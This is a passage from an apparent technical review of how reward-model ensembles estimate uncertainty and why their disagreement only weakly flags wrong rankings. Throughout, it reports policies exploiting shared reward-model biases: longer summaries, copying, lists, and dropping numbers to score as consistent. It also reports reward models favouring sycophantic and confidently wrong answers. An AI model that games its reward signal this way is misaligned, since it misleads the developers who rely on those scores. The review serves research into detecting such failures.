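When researchers introduce label errors deliberately, they know which labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the lower figure could be close to chance. If the best accuracy was 70%, for example, keeping 79% of it would mean 55%.

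Most models did better than that, and the formula for random errors explains why. Suppose the correct preference probability is $p$ and each label has a chance $\rho$ of being reversed. The probability that best fits the noisy labels is

$$p' = (1-\rho)\,p + \rho\,(1-p) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,p$$

With 30% of labels reversed, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.68 and one of 0.05 rises to 0.32. Every prediction moves towards 0.5 but stays on the same side of it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. As Shen and colleagues added noise, they saw the models' probabilities gather around 0.5.

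This makes a low margin harder to interpret. A pair with a clear winner can get a low margin because annotators mislabelled similar pairs. Models trained with different seeds may also disagree more often. For example, label noise of 30% would reduce a pair's best-fitting margin from 0.5 to 0.20. If the standard deviation between seeds stayed at 0.25, the chance that two models disagree would rise from about 5% to about a third.

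*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, to 75.7% when half were, and to 53.2% when all were. Half of random labels are correct by chance, so about 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the labels were wrong.

A reward model's accuracy can change little even when many of its individual rankings change. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and reversed up to half of the labels. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points but changed the preferred response on 11.3% of test pairs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

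Wu also reversed the labels of selected pairs. Reversing the 30% with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the smaller model's reward signal and changed 40% of its preferences. Reversing the 30% with the highest margins changed 23%, and reversing a random 30% changed about 20%.

If the low-margin labels had been random, reversing them should have made no difference. So either many of these pairs had a better response that annotators could identify, or something else about the selected pairs caused the harm. The finding is hard to reconcile with the ten-model study, in which Wang and colleagues improved a reward model by reversing the labels of its lowest-margin pairs. The results conflict if Wu ranked pairs by signed margin. If Wu ranked them by absolute margin, the two studies reversed different kinds of pair, because the lowest-ranked pairs in Wang and colleagues' study had strongly negative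 margins.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as depending on the content of the pair. If annotators consistently mislabel one kind of pair, reward models can learn the mistake as a rule. The models would then agree with the wrong labels, so these pairs would show neither a low mean nor disagreement between seeds.

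### Cases that look the same

The table gives the typical pattern for pairs outside the training data, assuming the models have otherwise learned well.

| Explanation | Average probability of the label | Spread late in training | Do seeds pick different winners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, correct label | Near 1 | Low | Rarely |
| Clear winner, wrong label | Near 0 | Low | Rarely |
| Label records a minority preference | Near 0 | Low | Rarely |
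| Correct label, but a surface feature misleads the models | Near 0 | Low | Rarely |
| Neither response is better | Near 0.5 | Low | Often |
| Correct label, but the models can't detect the difference | Near 0.5 | Low | Often |

The three explanations with a probability near 0 share the same pattern, as do the two near 0.5, so better statistics from the same models would not separate the explanations within either group. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a training method for noisy preference data, estimates whether each label is clean, reversed or attached to a tie. It has no category for a minority preference or a pair beyond the model's ability, so it has to treat each as one of those three.

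Training a larger model on other data can help show whether a smaller model failed to predict a pair's label because it lacked ability. If the larger model predicts the label, the smaller model probably did lack ability. If the larger model also scores the other response higher, the label may be wrong or unusual, or both models may share a weakness.

Telling an error from a minority preference requires human judgment. Asking the original annotators to explain their choices may not work. Wu showed 50 participants a response they had rejected and told them it was the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 trials, and some gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. It is better to ask new annotators who can't see the recorded label. If they all support the label, the models are probably wrong, and if they split, the pair is contested.

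Even if several new annotators all reject a label, it could still record a minority preference. When one person in five holds the minority view, five new annotators will all reject the label 33% of the time. With twenty annotators, that falls to about 1%. If the dataset identifies its annotators, a cheaper option is to check how the same person labelled similar pairs. For example, an annotator who chose the blunt answer probably meant to if they always prefer blunt answers, but may have clicked on the wrong response if they nearly always prefer gentle ones.

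## Does disagreement show where reward models are wrong?

On ordinary comparisons, disagreement between reward models is only a weak guide to their errors. Ensembles are wrong more often on pairs where their members disagree, but most of their errors are on other pairs, including some where the members agree almost perfectly. Checking how close the average prediction is to one half can find wrong rankings better than any measure of disagreement.

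### Choosing pairs to label

If reward models disagree where they haven't learned enough, training them on labels for disputed pairs should improve them more than training them on labels for random pairs. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using the kind of ensemble described earlier, in which each model trains on about half of the data. All the models started from a 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Gopher.

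The selection procedure repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the most promising one to the training set, until the set held 4,096. One version chose the comparison with the highest variance in the ensemble members' preference probabilities. Another chose the comparison on which a reward model's probability was closest to 0.5. A third picked an ensemble member at random and chose the comparison that member gave the highest reward. None did significantly better than random choice on either new Reddit summaries or news summaries.

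The result was surprising, because choosing comparisons by disagreement had saved labels on about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. Gleave and Irving suspect that choosing pairs by closeness to 0.5 failed because the labels were much more random on some pairs than on others. On a pair like the two birthday poems, where neither response is better, a new label is nearly random and gives the model little information. This would not affect which pairs were chosen if the labels were equally random on every pair, but here the differences in randomness were large enough to hide the differences in what the model had left to learn.

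Variance should avoid this problem, since it is zero when all the members output 0.5. It may have failed because it was a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, or because picking the comparisons with the highest variance was a poor way to use it. The comparisons may also have all been about equally informative, so that no method could have done much better than random choice.

### Testing against known probabilities

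To test the variance directly, Gleave and Irving built a dataset with known preference probabilities. They trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels at random from those predictions, so if the oracle gave the first response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, the new label had a 70% chance of favoring that response. They trained ensembles on a subset of the relabelled pairs.

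In this study, an ensemble's error on a pair is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its probability that one response is preferred and the oracle's, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. An ensemble that gives 0.5 for a pair of poems has no error if the oracle also gives 0.5, whichever poem was labeled better. An ensemble that gives 0.9 when the oracle gives 0.6 has some error, even though it ranks the responses correctly.

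The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities follow a roughly normal pattern, the one of two randomly chosen pairs with more disagreement has the larger error about 58% of the time with three members and 62% with 42. Gleave and Irving square the higher correlation and conclude that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in error, but that figure applies to the rankings of the pairs, not to the size of the errors.

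Larger language models gave slightly higher correlations. Training each ensemble member on a different sample of the data made no significant difference compared with varying only the random initialization of the output layers.

Gleave and Irving speculate that an ensemble with thousands of members might be good enough, but adding members beyond 42 would probably bring only small gains. A variance calculated from three members has a standard error about as large as the variance being estimated. With 42 members, the standard error falls to about a fifth of the variance, so most of this noise had gone by the time the correlation reached 0.36.

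The test also can't detect mistakes that the oracle shares with the ensemble. If both overrate long summaries, for example, the ensemble's predictions on those summaries count as correct.

In a smaller experiment, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a third "gold" reward model, whose scores served as the true quality of each response. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a language model trained to provoke disagreement. The paper concludes that disagreement is a useful warning when it is unusually high but is otherwise a poor indicator of quality. However, a low-quality response isn't necessarily one the reward models misjudge, since both can correctly give it a low score.

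### Why the link is weak

Gleave and Irving think their ensemble members were too alike. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model can learn from relatively few comparisons, because the pretrained model already represents much of what matters about a text. This benefit depends on the reward model staying close to the pretrained weights, which also keeps the ensemble members close to each other.

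*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar problem with ensemble members that each train a small set of added weights on top of a shared language model. Different random starts did not produce satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and the suspected cause is again a lack of diversity. To address this, the paper adds a term to the training loss that pushes the members' added weights in different directions.

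A simple model shows why similar members make disagreement less informative. Suppose that the correct margin for a pair is $t$, and that member $i$ gives it a margin of

$$d_i = t + c + u_i$$

where $c$ is an error that all the members share and $u_i$ is the member's own error. The shared error cancels when we compare the members, so their spread depends only on the $u_i$. The error of the average margin is

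$$m - t = c + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i$$

If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25, their average has a standard deviation of 0.11 with five members and 0.04 with 42. Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging mostly removes. Adding members does not reduce the shared error $c$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* likewise points out that a shared error moves the ensemble's mean without creating any disagreement.

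Disagreement can still help predict the shared error if both tend to be large on the same pairs. This is plausible when the training data contains little that is relevant to a pair, as with the Welsh tenancy answers, and could explain why the correlations are positive. But if all the members have learned to favour longer responses, they can make a large shared error on a kind of pair that is very common in the training data while hardly disagreeing.

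### Which measure finds the most errors?

Formenti and colleagues found a clearer link between disagreement and error on their 37,614 held-out comparisons. They sorted the comparisons by the variance of the preference probabilities from the ensemble's five members, then split them into ten equal groups. The ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the lowest-variance group to 59.4% in the highest.

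All five models started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, but each trained on its own set of about 10,000 comparisons, so the differences between them do not come only from random seeds. An "error" here means a ranking that contradicts the judgment of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than a person's.

The five models also differ from ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score. Each of the five turns a response into a list of 16 numbers and calculates a preference probability from the lists for two responses. It can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single-score model cannot do. Models with this extra freedom may need more data to learn the same preferences, so they may also disagree more than ordinary reward models.

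Formenti and colleagues compared measures using AUROC, which for variance is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures, which include 9,155 errors in total.

| Measure | AUROC | Error rate in the top tenth | Share of all errors in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the mean to one half | 0.707 | 47.5% | 20% |
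| Variance of probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% | 17% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.654 | 39.7% | 16% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 24.3% | 10% |

All three measures do better than chance, but a developer who rechecked the 10% of comparisons with the highest variance would catch only 17% of the errors. Even a perfect measure would catch only 41%, because there were more errors than comparisons to recheck.

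Closeness to one half has a built-in advantage in this test because, for a well-calibrated ensemble, it equals the expected error rate. When such an ensemble's mean probability is 0.7, the first response is labeled as preferred 70% of the time, so the ensemble's ranking contradicts the label on 30% of those pairs. The closeness of 0.7 to one half, as defined earlier, is also 0.3 (0.5 minus 0.2). Disagreement could predict errors better only by revealing pairs on which the ensemble is miscalibrated.

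Variance tends to be highest on close calls, so part of its AUROC may come from closeness. A better test of what disagreement adds would be to check whether, among pairs with the same mean probability, the ensemble is less accurate on those with higher variance.

A measure also scores higher on this test when it flags pairs that no model could predict, such as the two birthday poems. The poems and the Welsh tenancy answers get the same closeness score, but more training data would help only with the tenancy answers. The higher AUROC therefore does not show that closeness is better at finding errors a developer could correct.

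### Errors that all the members share

In the 10% of comparisons with the lowest variance, the ensemble's preference still differed from the judge's 8% of the time, or about 300 errors. Rechecking only the pairs on which the reward models disagree would miss these errors.

The ensemble's accuracy suggests that shared errors are common. When Formenti and colleagues averaged the five models' probabilities, accuracy rose to only 75.7%, compared with 74.1% to 75.2% for the single models. If five models with 74.7% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. The actual gain was about one point, so the errors overlapped heavily, even though the models had trained on different prompts. Models that differ only in fine-tuning seed also share their training data, so their errors probably overlap even more.

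Some of this overlap may come from the labels. The judge gave one answer for each comparison, and on close calls it might have answered differently if asked again. When a label is wrong or nearly random, five good models can all contradict it. The 8% figure and the small gain from averaging may make shared mistakes look more common than they are. Asking the judge again about a sample of the comparisons would show how much of the overlap comes from random labels, but it would not reveal the judge's consistent mistakes.

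### Searching for disputed pairs

Formenti and colleagues trained two language models against each other. The Leader answers a prompt first and is trained to keep the ensemble's disagreement low. The Follower, trained to provoke disagreement, then receives that answer and writes an alternative.

In one of the resulting pairs, the prompt asks how many packs of utensils John needs to get 50 spoons if each pack holds 30 utensils, split equally among knives, forks and spoons. The Leader's response is long and muddled but reaches the correct answer, 5. The Follower's response is a short calculation with the wrong answer, 17. The ensemble members disagree strongly about which response is better, perhaps because some give more weight to clear writing than others do.

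After training the two models on 2,000 prompts, Formenti and colleagues compared them with their untrained versions on new prompts. They flagged a pair if its variance exceeded that of 90% of the pairs from the untrained models. To decide which rankings were wrong, they asked the judge 11 times about each of 1,600 pairs from each version.

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
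| Pairs flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs the ensemble ranked wrongly | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Pairs both flagged and ranked wrongly | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong rankings among flagged pairs | about 44% | 29.7% |

The search more than doubled the share of generated pairs that were both flagged and wrong. But the ensemble made far fewer errors overall on the trained models' pairs, possibly because the untrained models often wrote two answers of similar quality, which are harder to rank.

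The benefit therefore depends on whether generating pairs or labelling them costs more. People labelling 100 flagged pairs would find about 30 errors in pairs from the trained models and about 44 in pairs from the untrained ones. Even 100 random pairs from the untrained models would contain about 34 errors. Human labels usually cost much more than generated text, so the untrained models look like the better source on this measure.

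The gap narrows if only clear errors count, meaning pairs where the judge favoured one response in at least about nine of its 11 answers and the ensemble favoured the other. Flagged pairs with clear errors made up 7.0% of all pairs for the trained models and 2.6% for the untrained ones, or roughly 22 and 26 of every 100 flagged pairs. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on corrected labels, so the experiment does not show whether retraining on either set of corrected pairs would make it more reliable.

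Disagreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with errors worth finding. A Follower trained against a fixed Leader satisfied every instruction in 28.3% of prompts on an instruction-following test, compared with 35.1% for one trained against a changing Leader. A language model may therefore learn to increase disagreement partly by ignoring what the user asked for.

### Model size and starting point

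The quality of an uncertainty estimate also depends on the underlying language model. *RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty on Qwen 3 language models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. It also tested them on Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen 3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

Two of the methods are ensemble designs described earlier, one with 20 output networks on a frozen language model and the other with eight sets of added weights. A third method uses dropout to get 20 predictions from one model. The fourth trains a single output layer on a frozen language model and calculates uncertainty from how well the training data determines that layer's weights.

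Each method gives a response a range of plausible scores instead of a single score. For the ensemble of output networks, the range runs from two standard deviations below the members' mean to two above it. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $C_T$ the share on which it is confident and right, and $C_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score:

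$$\text{score} = \frac{C_T}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}$$

For example, a model with 80% accuracy that is confident and right on 50% of pairs, and confident and wrong on 5%, scores 0.46. If its confident errors doubled to 10% of pairs with the other figures unchanged, the score would fall to 0.32. A model that is never confident scores zero, however accurate it is.

No method was best in every setting, and the starting model often mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the added-weights ensemble and the dropout method, which can adapt the language model's internal representation to the task.

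Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. Confident errors became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. These results are compatible with the slightly better correlations that Gleave and Irving found in larger models, since their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

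The predicted probabilities were usually well calibrated. Across the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, they differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The predicted ranges were less dependable for the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, where the observed frequencies for the ensemble of output networks fell outside them by much more than at smaller sizes.

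A reward model can be well calibrated even if its probabilities don't show which of its rankings are wrong. For example, a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly and always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but that probability is the same whether the ranking is right or wrong. A better starting model can make the predictions more accurate and still leave the remaining errors hard to detect. In an ensemble of output networks, all 20 members use the same frozen representation of each response, so if that representation leaves out a factual mistake, none of their scores can reflect it.

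## Why can reward models agree confidently on responses unlike their training data?

Reward models can agree confidently on an unfamiliar response when it has more of something they all learned to reward. If every model learned that longer summaries are better, they will all give an extremely long summary a high score, even if it is bad. The models are more likely to disagree when unfamiliar responses differ in ways that the training data gave little information about. Eisenstein and colleagues found both patterns in the same set of reward models.

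### Similar accuracy, different favourites

Their 25 reward models per task and size combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. For the third task, judging whether a news summary was consistent with its article, they trained the models on pairs of texts labeled by whether one follows from the other, instead of on preference pairs.

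The table shows the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, with the standard deviation between models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

Each reward model then scored a group of responses that a policy had written to the same prompt. The next table shows how often two reward models gave the same response the highest score. Random choices would match 50% of the time with two responses and 6% of the time with 16.

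| Task and reward model size | Best of 2, same pretraining seed | Best of 2, different pretraining seeds | Best of 16, same pretraining seed | Best of 16, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 90% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 89% | 78% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 86% | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 89% | 81% | 62% | 41% |
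| Assistant, 770 million | 87% | 81% | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 86% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed about which response was better in 10% to 14% of pairs. Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 19% to 22%. These figures measure seed-to-seed disagreement directly, because a choice between two responses is an ordinary preference pair. Larger models did not agree more often, and among models with the same pretraining seed, the larger ones agreed less often.

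Choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that the reward model overrates, and other reward models' scores for the chosen response show how large this effect is. For the largest models on the summarisation task, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 summaries, as chosen by one model, received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining seeds. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with different ones.

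Eisenstein and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models while training a policy on one of them. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each prompt and compared the models' rankings. The average correlation fell during training. It fell furthest when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

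### What the extra variety gained

If reward models with different pretraining seeds make more varied mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel more of them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five models. The table shows how often the response with the highest average score from the largest reward models beat one from the original policy.

| Scores used to choose the response | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
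|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes. As a check, the evaluation was repeated with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the single reward models worst on both tasks. It preferred the pretraining-seed ensemble's choices on summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on assistant replies.

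The two judges differed more about policies trained with reinforcement learning. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which training a policy harder made its responses worse. The T5 judge had apparently learned some of the same mistakes from the comparisons, so its ratings showed only part of the decline.

### Mistakes that the models shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for mistakes that averaging cannot cancel. They trained policies against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds and against each member separately, then examined how the responses had changed.

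| Task | What changed when the policy trained on the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Answers in list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the original post doubled |
| Factual consistency | Summaries became shorter |
| Factual consistency | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

The summaries lost numbers because leaving them out is a safe way to score well for consistency. If an article reports 14 injuries, a summary that says "17 people were hurt" contradicts it, but one that says "several people were hurt" does not. Leaving out numbers makes a summary less useful, but all the reward models rewarded it, and ensembles improved results on this task only slightly.

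The evidence for agreement is indirect because it comes from what the policies learned rather than from the spread of the reward models' scores. If policies trained on five different reward models all start writing longer summaries, the reward models probably all score longer summaries higher. The evidence from lists is weaker because only three of the five members pushed the share of lists to about 50%, so the ensemble may have followed a majority.

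The training data explains some of these changes better than others. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and reinforcement learning exaggerated both preferences. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The reward models may have learned to favour something that often comes with a list, such as covering many points, and then favoured lists in general.

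Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work on ensembles. An ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary where its members switch from one answer to the other, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy's responses away from the boundary, into regions where all the members may extend the same rule too far.

### A linear model of agreement and disagreement

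A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that all members describe a response by the same list of numerical features, such as its length and how many facts it contains. Each member $i$ multiplies the features by its own weights $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. The weights vary between members around an average $\bar w$. If $\Delta$ is the difference in features between two responses, the member's margin is

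$$d_i = w_i\cdot\Delta = \bar w\cdot\Delta + (w_i-\bar w)\cdot\Delta$$

The term $\bar w\cdot\Delta$ is the mean margin $m$, and the rest is the member's deviation from it. These deviations have a standard deviation of $s$ across members.

Now suppose that the difference between the responses becomes $t$ times as large without changing direction. For example, one summary might be 60 words longer than the other instead of 6, which gives $t = 10$. Every margin is then multiplied by $t$:

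$$m \to t\,m, \qquad s \to t\,s, \qquad \frac{m}{s} \to \frac{t\,m}{t\,s} = \frac{m}{s}$$

The chance that two members rank the pair in opposite orders depends on $m/s$, so it stays the same. But the preference probabilities move towards 0 or 1, where a spread in margins barely changes them.

The table shows this for two kinds of feature. The members have learned to reward the first. The training data contained almost no information about the second, so some members reward it and others penalise it.

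| | Learned feature, small difference | Learned feature, ten times larger | Untested feature, small difference | Untested feature, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability at the mean margin | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.21 |
| Chance that two members rank the pair oppositely | almost 0 | almost 0 | 50% | 50% |

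For the learned feature, the spread in margins grows tenfold while the spread in probabilities falls by more than two thirds, from 0.024 to 0.007. The 0.007 uses the straight-line approximation from earlier. With normally distributed margins it would be closer to 0.013, about half of 0.024. A developer who measures disagreement by probabilities would therefore conclude that the members have become more certain together. One who uses the standard deviation of margins would see more disagreement, although all the members still prefer the same response.

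The members split evenly on the untested feature at any distance from the training data, and they disagree more confidently as the distance grows. This is because each training pair changes the output layer's random starting weights only along the direction in which its two responses differ. If no pair differs in a feature, each member keeps its random starting weight for that feature. Some of these weights are positive and others negative, so their average is near zero.

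### How well does the linear model fit?

If scores grow in proportion, other reward models' scores should rise by the same share of the apparent improvement however many responses there are to choose from. In the best-of-many results for the largest models on the summarisation task, the scores from models with different pretraining seeds rose by 76% of the apparent improvement at both best of 2 and best of 64. For models with the same pretraining seed, the shares were 90% and 89%. The absolute gap between a model's own score and the score from models with different pretraining seeds grew from 0.15 at best of 2 to 0.53 at best of 64.

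The fit is slightly worse for the other sizes and for the assistant task, where the confirmed share fell by up to about four percentage points as the number of responses increased.

The confirmed shares can also be used to predict how often two models rank a pair oppositely. If the models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal spreads, the confirmed share equals the correlation between them. Correlations of 0.76 and 0.90 would produce opposite rankings on about 22% and 14% of pairs, which matches the observed rates for the largest models. So the gap in scores grew because the same moderate disagreement had a larger effect as selection became stricter, and it doesn't show that the models became less alike on the selected responses.

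The rank correlation between reward models did fall under reinforcement learning, which changes responses more than choosing the best of 64 does. The linear model can explain this too, if the policy's responses become similar in the features that raise every reward model's score. Suppose the policy learns to make every summary long. All the reward models may score these summaries higher than the old ones. But length no longer separates five long summaries from each other, so their ranking depends on features that the reward models weight differently.

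The models could therefore agree on a mistake and still disagree about which response is best. This may or may not have happened in the experiment. A direct test would compare new responses both with old ones and with each other.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- All members use the same features. This is exactly true if they share a frozen language model and roughly true if they differ only in fine-tuning seed. Models with different pretraining seeds have different features, though they may learn similar ones from similar text.
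- Each score is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights stay the same far from the training data. Real reward models may bend or level off, and many language models rescale their final representation, so no feature can grow without limit.
- The response changes in only one direction. A policy usually changes many features at once, some of which the members agree about and some of which they do not.

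Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide evidence on the second assumption. They tested whether a bias in a reward model corresponds to a single direction in its internal representation. For length, they took the average representation of long correct answers and subtracted the average for short correct ones. They then removed that direction from the representation of new responses:

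$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the representation and $p$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. When five reward models each ranked 64 answers to the same mathematics question, the average absolute correlation between answer length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy in choosing the best answer rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method also reduced the reward models' bias against hedged answers. It worked badly on sycophancy, the tendency to favour an answer because the user suggested it. Removing a direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The linear model therefore describes shared mistakes about length or tone better than mistakes that depend on whether the user is right.

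### Where shared preferences come from

Even reward models with different origins can share a bias. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, three from one developer but built on different language models and two from elsewhere. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". All five were also sycophantic. On questions they would otherwise have got right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.

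Preferences about length varied between models. The oldest model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An ensemble of old and new models might therefore disagree about length, but its members would still share a preference for confident wrong answers.

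Reward models may get shared preferences from the pretrained language model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models already showed the same difference before being trained as reward models.

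To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even 100,000 did not close the gap between either model and a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

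One-word answers differ from most responses that reward models learn from, so the preference data may only weakly constrain their scores. In the linear model, a randomly initialized output layer would make members disagree on such answers. The persistent difference between Llama and Gemma suggests that the pretrained representation also matters, perhaps because it places "love" or "freedom" close to other things that people reward. Members built on the same language model would share that arrangement even if their fine-tuning seeds differed. But the study compared different families of language models, so it doesn't show how much changing only the pretraining seed would affect these preferences.

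*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) points to the preference data instead. It examined how adding a short prefix changes a model's preferences. The language models had distinct patterns of bias before preference training, but the reward models built from them had similar ones. The paper concludes that training introduces most of the bias. The two studies measured different preferences, and some may be easier to overwrite than others.

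Reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed would share a bias from either source. Models that also differ in pretraining seed still share the same preference data, and their pretraining text still comes from the same place, which could explain why ensembles of them still rewarded longer summaries.

### Uncertainty that grows with distance

If members can agree on a response simply because they extend the same rule, the response's distance from the training data might be a better warning than disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods that measure this distance explicitly. Researchers call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it grows "away from the training data" (*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, 2021).

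The standard example is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. A function called a kernel measures the similarity. One common kernel gives two responses at distance $\delta$ a similarity of $k = e^{-\delta^2/2}$, which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Suppose that before training, the model expects every response to have a reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. It then learns that one response has a reward of exactly 2. For another response at distance $\delta$, its prediction and uncertainty are

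$$\text{mean} = 2k, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1-k^2}$$

| Distance from the known response | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

In the linear model, the predicted reward and its spread grow together, but here the predicted reward falls back to 0 while the uncertainty rises to its original level. A summary of extreme length would therefore get an average reward with high uncertainty instead of a confident high score.

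An ordinary Gaussian process is not practical for raw text, so it needs a neural network to represent each response first. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. SNGP also limits the weights of the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart stay roughly far apart in the network's representation. Without this limit, the network might represent a strange response almost identically to a normal one, and the output layer would assign both similar uncertainty.

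*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the resulting variance as proportional to the distance from the training examples in that representation. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of such methods, SNGP matches ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs and takes little more compute than running one model. But it does not capture the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have found, which ensembles are meant to measure. The two approaches could therefore complement each other.

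Some uncertainty methods look similar but do not solve the problem of shared extrapolation. One is the single-output-layer method in *RewardUQ*. If the layer has weights $\theta$, the reward and uncertainty for a response with representation $z$ are

$$r = \theta\cdot z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

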